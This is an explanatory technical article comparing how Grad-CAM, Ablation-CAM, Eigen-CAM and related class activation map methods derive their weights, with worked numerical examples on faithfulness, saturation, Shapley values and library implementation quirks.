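# Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM: how the choice of weights affects the faithfulness and stability of heatmaps

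## What is a class activation map, and where do the weights enter?

A class activation map (CAM) is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image led a neural network to assign it a particular class, such as "collie" or "palace". CAMs are used with convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that slide small filters over a picture. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of numbers, and a CAM is a weighted sum of those grids, stretched to the size of the image. The many CAM methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

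People use these heatmaps to find out whether a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. The heatmaps centred on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This kind of diagnosis works only if the heatmap reflects what the classifier used, and the choice of weights affects whether it does.

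### From image to class score

A greyscale image is stored as a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a much smaller grid of numbers (3 by 3, say) learned in training. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the filter value on top of it, and writes the sum of the products into one cell of a new grid. It then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. The finished grid is the filter's feature map, or channel, written A_k for filter k. A large value in a cell means, roughly, that the filter's pattern is present at that place. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero, and a pooling step often shrinks the map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

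Classifiers stack many such layers, and each layer runs its filters over the feature maps of the one before. Early layers respond to edges and corners, later ones to more abstract patterns such as parts of objects. The maps also get smaller. In VGG-16, an older network that CAM researchers still use for testing, the last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 maps from a 224 by 224 image. The target layer is the one whose maps go into the heatmap, usually the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues consider the last convolutional layer the best compromise between abstract content and spatial detail, since the layers after it may discard position.

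The layers after the target layer form the head, which turns the feature maps into a score y_c for each class, also called the logit. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%. With two classes, scores of 3 and 1 become confidences of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 5 and 3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A class can therefore gain confidence just because another class's score fell, so it matters whether a method explains the confidence or, like Grad-CAM, the score.

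### The common recipe

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, give the form that most of them share. In the notation used here it is

M_c = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A_k )

The class activation map M_c is the cell-by-cell sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight w_k, with negative totals set to zero. M_c has the same small grid as the feature maps, so software upsamples it to the size of the image by interpolating between cells, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

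Take a target layer with just two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

```
A_1 =  4  2        A_2 =  0  2
       0  0               0  4
```

If the weights for the class "cat" are w_1 = 1 and w_2 = −0.5, the weighted sum is 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and −2 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the −2 to 0, and dividing by the maximum leaves 1 and 0.25 in the top row and zeros in the bottom row, so the heatmap is hottest at the top left. If the weights for "dog" are −0.5 and 1, the same feature maps give −2 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 4 in the bottom row. Changing only the weights has moved the hot spot to the bottom right.

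The ReLU sets negative cells to zero, and these tend to belong to other classes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, Grad-CAM's error in locating objects on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from about 60% to 75%.

Upsampling also assumes that the top-left cell of a feature map represents the top-left part of the image. *FAME* (2026) examined this assumption in face-recognition networks of different depths. In a shallow network, each cell corresponded to a fixed patch of the face, but in deeper ones, the cells along the top edge of the map contained information from the middle of the face. A heatmap can therefore be somewhat misplaced even when its weights are good.

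### The original CAM

The original CAM needs no new calculation to find its weights, because the network already contains them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks whose head has two steps. The first, global average pooling (GAP), replaces each feature map with its mean. The second is a single linear layer, which multiplies each mean by a weight and adds the products:

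y_c = Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k)

The weight w_k connects feature map k to class c. (The linear layer can also add a constant, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.) Averaging and adding can happen in either order, so y_c is also the mean of Σ_k w_k A_k over all cells. That sum is the heatmap before ReLU, which the original method did not apply. In the example above, the two feature maps each have a mean of 1.5, so the "cat" score is 1 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The four cells of the weighted sum, 4, 1, 0 and −2, also average 0.75. This heatmap divides the class score exactly among the grid cells, so the case for treating it as an explanation is about as strong as for any method in this family.

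This method works only if the head has this form. VGG-16 and AlexNet, two standard networks of the time, end in several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. The first of these layers has thousands of units, each with a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, and their outputs pass through ReLU and into further layers. As a result, no single weight links feature map k to class c. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the fully connected layers with GAP and one linear layer, then trained the networks further. The share of ImageNet pictures for which the top guess was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although adding two convolutional layers brought AlexNet back to 44.9%. The heatmap also explains the altered network rather than the original one that somebody wanted to understand.

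### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM removes the restriction by computing a weight where none is there to read. Its tool is the gradient. For a single cell of a feature map, the gradient of y_c is the rate at which the class score changes as the value in that cell changes, with everything else held fixed. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. One backward pass through the head, the same procedure that drives training, yields the gradient for every cell at once. Selvaraju and colleagues then average over the cells of each map:

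w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

Z is the number of cells in the map, and i and j index its rows and columns. If the gradients for A_1 in the example are 2, 1, 1 and 0, then w_1 = 1. If those for A_2 are −1, −1, 0 and 0, then w_2 = −0.5. These weights give the same "cat" heatmap as before.

On a GAP network, this gives the original CAM. The score depends on each cell only through the mean, so the gradient in every cell is w_k/Z, where w_k is now the linear layer's weight. The average is therefore also w_k/Z, and the factor 1/Z disappears in the rescaling because it is the same for all maps. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) derives the weights for a simple network with several fully connected layers. Each route from a feature map to the class score contributes the product of the weights along it. The feature map's weight is the sum of these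 products over all routes that pass only through active units, divided by the number of cells. Which units are active depends on the image, so the same feature map can have different weights in different images.

A gradient measures only how the score responds to a tiny change in a feature. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the feature would lower the score a great deal. Researchers call this saturation, and it is one of the main reasons they looked for other weights.

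The three methods differ in how they set w_k, the weight of feature map k. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score, averaged over the map's cells. Ablation-CAM (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses the fraction of the class score that is lost when the map is set to zero. Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses the map's share in the main direction along which the activations vary, regardless of the class.

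### What makes a heatmap good

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap shows the parts of the image the classifier used, whether or not they look sensible to a person. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water.

Localisation is how well the heatmap agrees with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. It is easy to measure, and CAMs can do well on it. On ImageNet, the best network of Zhou and colleagues had a localisation error of 37.1% without training on any boxes, against 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with them. But good localisation does not establish faithfulness. In the duck example, a heatmap that fits the duck's outline would score well but be wrong about the classifier. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a similar result. Of the existing methods it tested, LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was the best at placing its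 hottest point on the object. But its heatmaps changed little when the researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, so they depended more on the image than on what the classifier had learned.

Stability, or robustness, is how little the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly and the classifier's output stays the same. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who altered images imperceptibly and got different heatmaps even though the predicted label did not change. Those heatmaps came from methods other than CAMs. Such instability is a bad sign, but stability alone is only weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that returned the same grey square for every image would be perfectly stable.

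A method is class-discriminative if it gives different heatmaps for different classes in the same image. In one photograph of a domed building, the original CAM highlighted the round upper part for the class "dome" and the flat lower part for "palace". Eigen-CAM's formula doesn't include the class, so its standard heatmap is the same for every class.

The main experiment of Taimeskhanov and colleagues shows that a heatmap can look right and still be unfaithful. They built a variant of VGG-16 and, throughout training, held at zero the weights that connect the lower nine rows of the final 14 by 14 feature maps to the head. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot influence any class score. The network still classified well, with a top-five accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, against 90.4% without the block. The researchers then generated 100 pictures of one animal stacked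 on another of the same species, cropped so that one animal lay mostly in the blocked rows. A heatmap covering both animals looks like a good explanation to a person, but it is false for this network because most of the lower animal cannot affect the class score.

Their measure of heat in the dead zone runs from 0, the correct value here, to 100, and a heatmap of even brightness would score about 49. Grad-CAM averaged 21.6, Ablation-CAM 20.8 and Eigen-CAM 55.8. So Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM concentrate on the part of the image that counts, though both still put some heat in the dead zone, and Eigen-CAM does no better than a heatmap of even brightness.

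Misplaced heat comes as much from multiplying each whole feature map by one weight as from the choice of weight. Take a 2×2 feature map with a 3 at the top left, a 3 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, and a head that multiplies the top-left cell by 2 and every other cell by 0. The class score is 6, all from the top-left cell. The gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0, so Grad-CAM's weight is their average, 0.5, and the heatmap has 1.5 in both corners. Any other positive weight would also leave the two corners equally hot. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient. Their method put no heat on the part of the image that the network could not use, but it also put none on much of the part that the network could use. The problem does not arise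 in GAP networks, because the head treats all cells of a map alike. Draelos and Carin proved that their method, Grad-CAM and the original CAM give identical heatmaps for these networks.

### Current practice

Research on CAMs has largely moved on to sharper maps and to transformers, a newer type of network without convolutional feature maps, but the older methods remain in everyday use. Eshghi and colleagues judge Grad-CAM and its close relatives the fastest and most convenient tools for a first look at a classifier, because they usually need one forward and one backward pass. In their view, methods that avoid gradients often improve faithfulness or localisation but can take more computation. Ablation-CAM, for example, has to run the head again for every feature map it removes. They describe Eigen-CAM as simple and robust to failures in the classifier's final layers, but note that its maps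 may not distinguish between classes. They are wary of ranking methods across papers, because researchers use different target layers, thresholds and ways of masking the image.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also teaches newcomers Grad-CAM, in three steps that match the recipe above. Applied researchers still choose it, and some check it first. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a classifier for crop diseases, uses Grad-CAM for its illustrations after comparing it with a later variant, Grad-CAM++, on tests that mask parts of the image. The paper warns that a plausible-looking map is not evidence of faithfulness. Grad-CAM passed the paper's test with randomised weights, because its heatmaps lost all correspondence to the leaf.

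## How does Ablation-CAM turn a drop in class score into a weight?

Ablation-CAM bases each feature map's weight on how far the class score falls when that map is removed and the rest of the network is run again. Desai and Ramaswamy proposed the method in response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps, and it needs no gradients. Its main advantage is that removing a map can reveal an effect that does not show up in the gradient because of saturation.

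### The algorithm

For one image and one class c, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the network. Store the target layer's feature maps and the class score y_c.
2. Set every cell of one feature map, A_k, to zero and leave the other maps as they are.
3. Run the head on the altered maps and record the new class score, y_c^k.
4. Turn the drop, y_c − y_c^k, into the weight w_k.
5. Restore A_k, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other map.
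6. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, apply ReLU and upsample, as with any CAM.

In the small example from the previous section, A_1 has 4 and 2 in its top row and zeros below. A_2 has a 2 at the top right, a 4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. The head averages each map, multiplies the averages by 1 and −0.5, and adds the results to get a "cat" score of 0.75.

| Map set to zero | New score | Drop | Drop divided by y_c |
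|---|---|---|---|
| A_1 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A_2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

A_2 was evidence against "cat", so removing it raises the score and its drop is negative. The weights of 2 and −1 are double the earlier ones, so the rescaled heatmap is the same as before, with 1 and 0.25 in the top row.

Ablation-CAM applies the ReLU after summing the weighted maps, so a map with a negative drop still affects the heatmap. In the top right cell, A_1 contributes 4 and A_2 subtracts 2. If the method discarded A_2 because of its negative drop, that cell would end up at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

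### Slope or fraction

Desai and Ramaswamy's paper contains two formulas for the weight. The reasoning starts from a slope:

w_k = (y_c − y_c^k) / ||A_k||

Here ||A_k|| measures the map's overall size. On a graph of the class score as A_k grows from zero to its actual values, the gradient is the slope of the curve at its end, while this weight is the slope of a straight line from the curve's start to its end. If the curve climbs early and then flattens, the gradient is near zero but the line still slopes upwards.

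For the actual heatmaps, the paper uses a fraction:

w_k = (y_c − y_c^k) / y_c

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes this as roughly setting ||A_k|| to the class score, y_c. This substitution changes the maps' relative weights, because ||A_k|| differs from map to map and y_c does not. When y_c is positive, dividing every drop by it doesn't change the rescaled heatmap, so the fraction produces the same heatmap as the raw drop.

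Suppose map P has one active cell, a 6 at the top left, and map Q has one active cell, a 1 at the bottom right. The class score is 0.5 times P's cell plus 3 times Q's cell, which is 6, and removing either map lowers the score by 3. If ||A_k|| is the sum of the map's cells, the slope weights are 3/6 = 0.5 for P and 3/1 = 3 for Q, so the heatmap has a 3 in both corners, matching the equal drops. The fraction gives both maps a weight of 3/6 = 0.5, so the heatmap has 3 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right, because P's large activation counts once in the drop and again when the weight multiplies the map.

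The slope is therefore better justified than the fraction. Fu and colleagues used the slope in their tests, taking ||A_k|| to be the sum of the map's cells. This makes the values that a map adds to the heatmap before ReLU sum exactly to the drop in class score from removing that map, a property they call sensitivity. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, define Ablation-CAM by the fraction, so papers that report results for "Ablation-CAM" do not always test the same weights.

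The fraction also fails when the class score is negative, because dividing by y_c then reverses the sign of every weight. Suppose the head in the "cat" example subtracts 2 from every class score. The confidences and the drops (1.5 and −0.75) stay the same, but y_c is now −1.25, so the weights become −1.2 and 0.6. The only positive cell in the heatmap is now at the bottom right, where the evidence against "cat" lies.

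The class a network ranks first usually has a positive score, so many users will never encounter this problem. It matters for anyone who wants a heatmap for a class the network rates as unlikely, and for classifiers that apply a sigmoid to each class separately. A sigmoid turns one score into a confidence between 0 and 1, and a confidence below 50% always means a negative score. Dividing by the absolute value of y_c, or not dividing at all, would solve the problem. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, the CAM library pytorch-grad-cam divides by the original score whatever its sign.

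### Why the class score and not the confidence

Ablation-CAM measures the drop in the class score before softmax or sigmoid is applied. A drop in softmax confidence would be harder to interpret because it also depends on the scores of the other classes.

Sigmoid and softmax also distort the relative sizes of the drops. Suppose removing one map lowers a score from 10 to 9 and removing another lowers it from 10 to 5. The second drop is five times as large as the first. After a sigmoid, the drops in confidence are 0.008 and 0.66 percentage points, so the second is about 85 times as large.

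Class scores have a weakness too, because they can change while the network's confidences stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered to add the same extra term to every class score. The term depended strongly on one corner of the final pooling layer. The change badly distorted Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the scores, but left the confidences and the heatmaps computed from them unchanged. Ablation weights based on scores have the same weakness, since removing a map that is active in that corner changes the extra term and therefore the drop.

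An effect this large requires someone to tamper with the network, so it isn't a reason to expect distorted heatmaps from ordinary training. It does show that a score-based heatmap explains a quantity that the predictions alone don't determine. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours confidences in general but makes an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. For ablation, a third option is to use the difference between two class scores, which cancels any term they share. Finer-CAM, one of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, explains a class this way by comparing it with a similar class.

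### Does removing a map get round saturation?

In a simple case it does. Let s_1 and s_2 be the total activations of two feature maps, and let the class score be

y = min(1, s_1 + s_2)

If two feature maps contribute s_1 and s_2 to a class score of min(1, s_1 + s_2), a network can compute that score with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − s_1 − s_2). When s_1 = 1.5 and s_2 = 0.2, the sum is 1.7 and the score is 1. A tiny change in either map leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and Grad-CAM gives neither map any weight. Removing the first map lowers the score to 0.2, a drop of 0.8. Removing the second leaves the score at min(1, 1.5) = 1, so Ablation-CAM gives weight only to the first map.

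Suppose a third map contributes a little on its own, so that y = min(1, s_1 + s_2) + 0.1 × s_3, with s_3 = 1. The gradients are 0, 0 and 0.1, so Grad-CAM puts all its heat on the third map, which accounts for only 0.1 of the score of 1.1. Removing each map in turn lowers the score by 0.8, 0 and 0.1. Saturation can therefore make a heatmap misleading, not just faint, because it removes the gradient for some maps but leaves it for others.

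Evidence from Fu and colleagues suggests that this is not the usual reason why Grad-CAM and ablation disagree in real networks. They tested VGG-16 on ImageNet's validation images, using the class that the network ranked first. For each feature map, they compared the actual drop in the class score with the total that the map added to the heatmap. The mismatch came to 31.3% of the drops for Grad-CAM and 8.5% for XGrad-CAM, their own method.

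XGrad-CAM uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, but when it averages them over the cells of a map, it gives more weight to cells with larger activations. If large drops had often occurred with gradients near zero, XGrad-CAM would have missed them too. Most of Grad-CAM's mismatch must therefore come from its plain average, which counts inactive and strongly active cells equally. These results are averages over many pictures, though, so saturation could still be severe in some of them.

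### The saturated sigmoid

The supplement to Desai and Ramaswamy's paper also appears to show the effect of saturation, using five photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose images often contain several labelled classes. All five photographs saturate an output of a VGG-16 network. Four contain two classes, such as a horse and a person, and in these Grad-CAM's heatmap for one class extends onto the other, while Ablation-CAM's stays on the correct class.

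The saturation here is in the sigmoid at the very end of the network. It turns the score y_c into the confidence p = 1/(1 + e^(−y_c)), and its curve is nearly flat when the score is high. A gradient taken from the confidence is therefore tiny. By the chain rule, it equals

∂p / ∂A_k(i,j) = p(1 − p) × ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the score, so it is the same for every cell of every feature map. At a score of 8, it is about 0.000335. Grad-CAM weights of 1 and −0.5 shrink to 0.000335 and −0.000168, but their ratio does not change. Dividing the finished heatmap by its maximum cancels the factor and gives the same heatmap as the class score would.

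The exception is a score above about 17, where the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Then 1 − p becomes zero, so every weight becomes zero and the heatmap is blank, but it still doesn't move from the horse to the person. If the gradient comes from the class score, as in standard Grad-CAM, the sigmoid is not involved.

So the flat sigmoid cannot explain the misplaced heat in these photographs. The cause must lie earlier, either in saturation inside the head, as in the example with three maps, or in the averaging of gradients. The photographs are also hand-picked, so they don't show how often Ablation-CAM does better on saturated outputs.

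### Redundant maps and Shapley values

Because Ablation-CAM removes one map at a time, it can miss the importance of maps that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example, y = min(1, s_1 + s_2), if both activations are 1, removing either map lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the score at 1. Both drops are therefore zero, although removing both maps would lower the score to 0. With the third map added as before, the drops are 0, 0 and 0.1, so Ablation-CAM puts all its heat on the least important map, just as Grad-CAM did.

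The drops can also overstate the maps' combined contribution. If y = ReLU(s_1 + s_2 − 1) and both activations are 1, the score is 1 and removing either map reduces it to 0. Each map is credited with the whole score, so the drops add up to twice the score.

The Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games, deals with both cases. Start with all the feature maps at zero and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each restored map changes the class score by some amount. A map's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

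φ_k = average over orders of [ y_c(S and k) − y_c(S) ]

S is the set of maps restored before map k. In the redundant example, whichever map is restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.5. The table compares the three measures for y = min(1, s_1 + s_2).

| Activations (s_1, s_2) | Gradients | Drops | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
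| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out four conditions, and this way of dividing a score is the only one that meets them all. A map that never changes the score gets zero. Two maps that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares. The shares add up to the difference between the score with all the maps and the score with none. If the score is a weighted sum of two other quantities, each map's share is the same weighted sum of its shares of those quantities.

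The drop in Ablation-CAM is the change in score from adding a map after all the others. Jung and Oh therefore treat it as an approximation to the Shapley value, and they note that the drops need not add up to the score. Fu and colleagues found that, in VGG-16, the sum of the drops differed from the class score by 14.5% on average. Part of that difference comes from constants that the head adds rather than from overlap between maps.

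Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible because the 512 maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer have 2^512 combinations. Jung and Oh instead estimated them by averaging over 10,000 random orders of the maps, which takes about five million evaluations of the head for each image. They then compared other methods' weights with these estimates on 500 images from each of three datasets, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional.

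| Weights | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |

The figures for Ablation-CAM suggest that fully redundant pairs have little effect on the overall pattern of weights in VGG-16, although such pairs are easy to construct in theory. The agreement is weaker on PASCAL VOC and COCO, whose images tend to contain several objects.

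The low figures for Grad-CAM are harder to interpret because its weights measure a map's contribution per unit of activation, while a drop or a Shapley value measures the map's total contribution. In a network whose head is an average followed by a linear layer, the Shapley value of map k is its linear weight times its mean activation, while Grad-CAM's weight is proportional to the linear weight alone. Shapley values and Grad-CAM weights therefore differ even when nothing is saturated and no maps overlap. Because a Shapley value already includes the map's activation, using it directly as a weight counts large activations twice, as the fraction does. Dividing it by the sum of the map's cells first would avoid this.

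LIFT-CAM, Jung and Oh's method, estimates the Shapley values in a single backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents saturation as a flaw of gradient methods. DeepLIFT compares the network's actual activations with a reference, here the target layer with all its maps at zero. For each ReLU, it uses the slope of the straight line between the ReLU's output for the reference and its actual output, whereas a gradient uses the slope at one point. For activations of 1.5 and 0.2, this gives the two maps 0.88 and 0.12, close to the Shapley values of 0.9 and 0.1. For activations of 1 and 1, it gives each map 0.5, so it credits the redundant pair that ablation misses. The estimate is exact when the head is linear.

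Jung and Oh also checked whether better estimates of the Shapley values lead to better heatmaps. They kept only the part of each picture that the heatmap marked as important and measured how much confidence the network lost. On PASCAL VOC, the average loss fell from 22.9% with a single random order to 16.7% with 100 orders. On ImageNet it fell only from 28.2% to 27.5%, so the extra computation helped very little there.

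Other methods apply Shapley values differently. *Shap-CAM* (2022) uses the class probability instead of the class score. Cai divides the score among the locations of the grid instead of among the feature maps, and estimates each location's share from the gradient and the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes. This is fast, but the gradient and the Hessian only describe how the score behaves near the current activations. On the flat part of min(1, s_1 + s_2) both are zero, so if the two activations were at different locations, the estimate would give neither location a share. A method that uses Shapley values can therefore still fail when the score saturates.

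### Run time and grouping

Running the head this many times makes Ablation-CAM slower than Grad-CAM. Fu and colleagues timed both on VGG-16 with a single graphics card. Ablation-CAM took 0.735 seconds per picture, 35 times as long as Grad-CAM's 0.021 seconds. The difference hardly matters for one picture, but at these speeds ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would take about 10 hours with Ablation-CAM and about 17 minutes with Grad-CAM.

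Cai estimates that such methods typically require hundreds of times as much computation as gradient-based ones, but the amount depends heavily on the implementation. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers account for less than 1% of the multiplications in a forward pass, so running them 512 times takes only about as much arithmetic as four complete passes. The pytorch-grad-cam code doesn't take full advantage of this. It stores the target layer's output and ablates 32 maps at a time, but it also runs 32 copies of the image through all the earlier layers and then discards the result. A comment in the code acknowledges that those layers' results are not stored.

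The library ablates every map by default, but an experimental option skips some of them. This option makes a rough mask of the active area with a method based on Eigen-CAM, then scores each map by how much of its activation falls inside the mask. It ablates the maps with the highest and lowest scores and gives the rest a weight of zero.

Grouping the feature maps is another way to save time. *Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) sorts them into clusters, then splits each cluster repeatedly to form a binary tree. It measures the effect of removing each subgroup and prunes the tree as it goes, so it doesn't have to test every map separately. It takes less than half as long as Ablation-CAM. Cluster-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues list among the gradient-free methods, also begins by clustering the feature maps. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) works with groups too, and needs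 only dozens of queries to the network.

Removing maps in groups could also help with redundancy. If the two maps with activations of 1 and 1 are in the same group, removing the group lowers the score from 1 to 0 and reveals their joint effect. But if the clustering separates them, or a tree splits the pair further down, both drops are zero again. To benefit, a grouped method would have to keep the score drop for the whole group.

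### What counts as removing a map?

Setting a map to zero makes sense when the target layer ends in a ReLU, because the activations are never negative and an all-zero map means that the filter did not detect its pattern anywhere. Some newer networks use activation functions that allow small negative values. Zero is then just one value within the normal range, and the implementer has to choose what to put in place of a removed map.

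pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction* presents the library as a tool for diagnosing predictions and a benchmark for new methods, so its choice affects other people's comparisons. According to the code on Hugging Face, it uses zero if the smallest activation in the layer is exactly zero. Otherwise it fills the map with the smallest activation minus 10 million, and a comment notes that this deviates from the paper.

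If a ReLU comes directly after the target layer, it turns the huge negative number into zero, so the number does no harm. Without that ReLU, the number changes what the Ablation-CAM weight means. In a head that averages each map and applies a linear layer, setting map k to zero lowers the score by the map's linear weight times its mean activation. Filling the map with −10 million instead lowers the score by about 10 million times the linear weight, however active the map was. In a head with further ReLUs, such a number also pushes the units far outside their range during training.

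In this case, a map's weight also depends on its place in the batch. The code processes the maps in batches of 32 and takes the smallest activation across the whole batch, including the copies it has already altered. The filling value therefore drops by another 10 million with every map, from about −10 million for the first in the batch to −320 million for the last. With a linear head, two maps with equal linear weights can get ablation weights that differ by a factor of 32. Anyone who runs this code on a network with negative activations should first check the smallest value in the target layer.

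Captum, another library for PyTorch, lets the user supply the replacement value, so a user could replace a feature map with its average over many pictures instead of zero. By default, Captum replaces every cell of a layer separately, so Ablation-CAM requires a mask that groups the cells of each map. With the average as the replacement, the drop in class score would be close to zero for a map that is about equally active in every picture, even if the score depends heavily on that map. Zero is therefore better for finding out what the score depends on, while the average is better for finding out what sets this picture apart from others.

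## When do ablation and gradient weights give the same heatmap?

Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM give the same heatmap when the network's head only averages each feature map and applies one linear layer, provided that Ablation-CAM divides each drop in class score by the map's total activation. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as networks with this kind of head. The two heatmaps differ in networks such as VGG-16, whose heads contain several fully connected layers. A small correction to the gradient weights removes most of that difference.

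### Networks with global average pooling

In a GAP network, the class score is

y_c = b + Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k)

Here b is a constant and w_k is the linear layer's weight for map k. In such a network, Grad-CAM gives map k the weight w_k/Z, where Z is the number of cells in each map.

Setting A_k to zero lowers the score by w_k · mean(A_k) and leaves everything else alone. The slope version of Ablation-CAM divides this drop by the sum of the map's cells, which is Z · mean(A_k):

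(y_c − y_c^k) / Σ_ij A_k(i,j) = w_k · mean(A_k) / (Z · mean(A_k)) = w_k/Z

Fu and colleagues give this proof. The original CAM's weight, w_k, differs only by the constant factor 1/Z, so all three methods agree. (For a map that is zero everywhere the formula gives 0/0, but such a map adds nothing to the heatmap whatever its weight.)

The heatmaps match because the score changes linearly as a feature map is scaled from zero to its actual values, so the gradient at those values equals the average slope over the whole range. Saturation and redundancy cannot occur in a linear head.

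The result holds only if the target layer feeds the pooling step directly. If a ReLU comes between them, the gradient is zero at cells with negative values and w_k/Z at the others, so the equality fails. The weights must also be computed from the class score before softmax. Softmax is nonlinear, so weights based on confidence can differ even in a ResNet.

The third requirement is the division by the map's total activation, and the published heatmaps of Desai and Ramaswamy don't meet it. They divide the drop by y_c, which gives

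w_k · mean(A_k) / y_c

The class score y_c is the same for all maps, so rescaling removes it but not mean(A_k). For example, two maps with four cells each, A_1 = (4, 0, 0, 0) and A_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0), have means of 1 and 0.5. With linear weights of 1 and 2 and b = 0, each map contributes 1 to a class score of 2.

| Method | Weight of A_1 | Weight of A_2 | Heatmap | Peak to other active cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
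| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 to 1 |
| Ablation-CAM, slope | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 to 1 |
| Ablation-CAM, published fraction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 4 to 1 |

The fraction can change which cell is hottest. If the linear weight of A_2 is 5 instead of 2, Grad-CAM gives 1 in the first cell and 1.25 in the next two, while the fraction gives about 1.14 in the first cell and 0.71 in the next two. The "cat" example in the earlier sections did not show this effect because both of its maps had a mean of 1.5.

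The library pytorch-grad-cam uses the fraction, so its Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM heatmaps will usually differ on a ResNet. The whole difference comes from the extra factor of mean(A_k), so it isn't evidence that ablation captures information that the gradients don't.

### Heads with fully connected layers

When the head contains ReLUs, the line can bend, and the two slopes can differ. Fu and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs and max-pooling. Writing g_k(i,j) for the gradient of y_c with respect to cell (i,j) of map k,

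y_c = Σ_k Σ_ij g_k(i,j) · A_k(i,j) + ε

So the class score equals the sum of gradient times activation over all cells of all maps, plus a bias term ε. The proof works backwards from the class score one layer at a time:

- In a linear layer, each output is a sum of inputs times weights, plus a constant called the bias. The weights are the gradients.
- A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged, with a gradient of 1, or outputs zero, with a gradient of 0. In both cases the output is the gradient times the input, with no constant.
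- Max-pooling copies its largest input, which has a gradient of 1, and ignores the rest, which have a gradient of 0.

The chain rule combines these steps. The term ε includes each bias in the head, multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to that bias's unit.

The saturated score from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − s_1 − s_2), has two biases of 1 and shows how ε can change with the activations. With activations of 0.3 and 0.2, the ReLU is active, both gradients are 1, and the products add up to the full score of 0.5. The two biases cancel, so ε is 0. With activations of 1.5 and 0.2, the ReLU is off, both gradients are 0, and ε is 1. The identity still holds, but the bias term now makes up the entire score, so none of it is attributed to the feature maps.

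### XGrad-CAM

Fu and colleagues wanted weights that satisfy two axioms, which are properties they think any CAM should have. Both axioms concern the total a map adds to the heatmap before ReLU, which is the map's weight times the sum of its cells.

- Sensitivity: each map's total equals the drop in class score when that map is removed, so w_k · Σ_ij A_k(i,j) = y_c − y_c^k.
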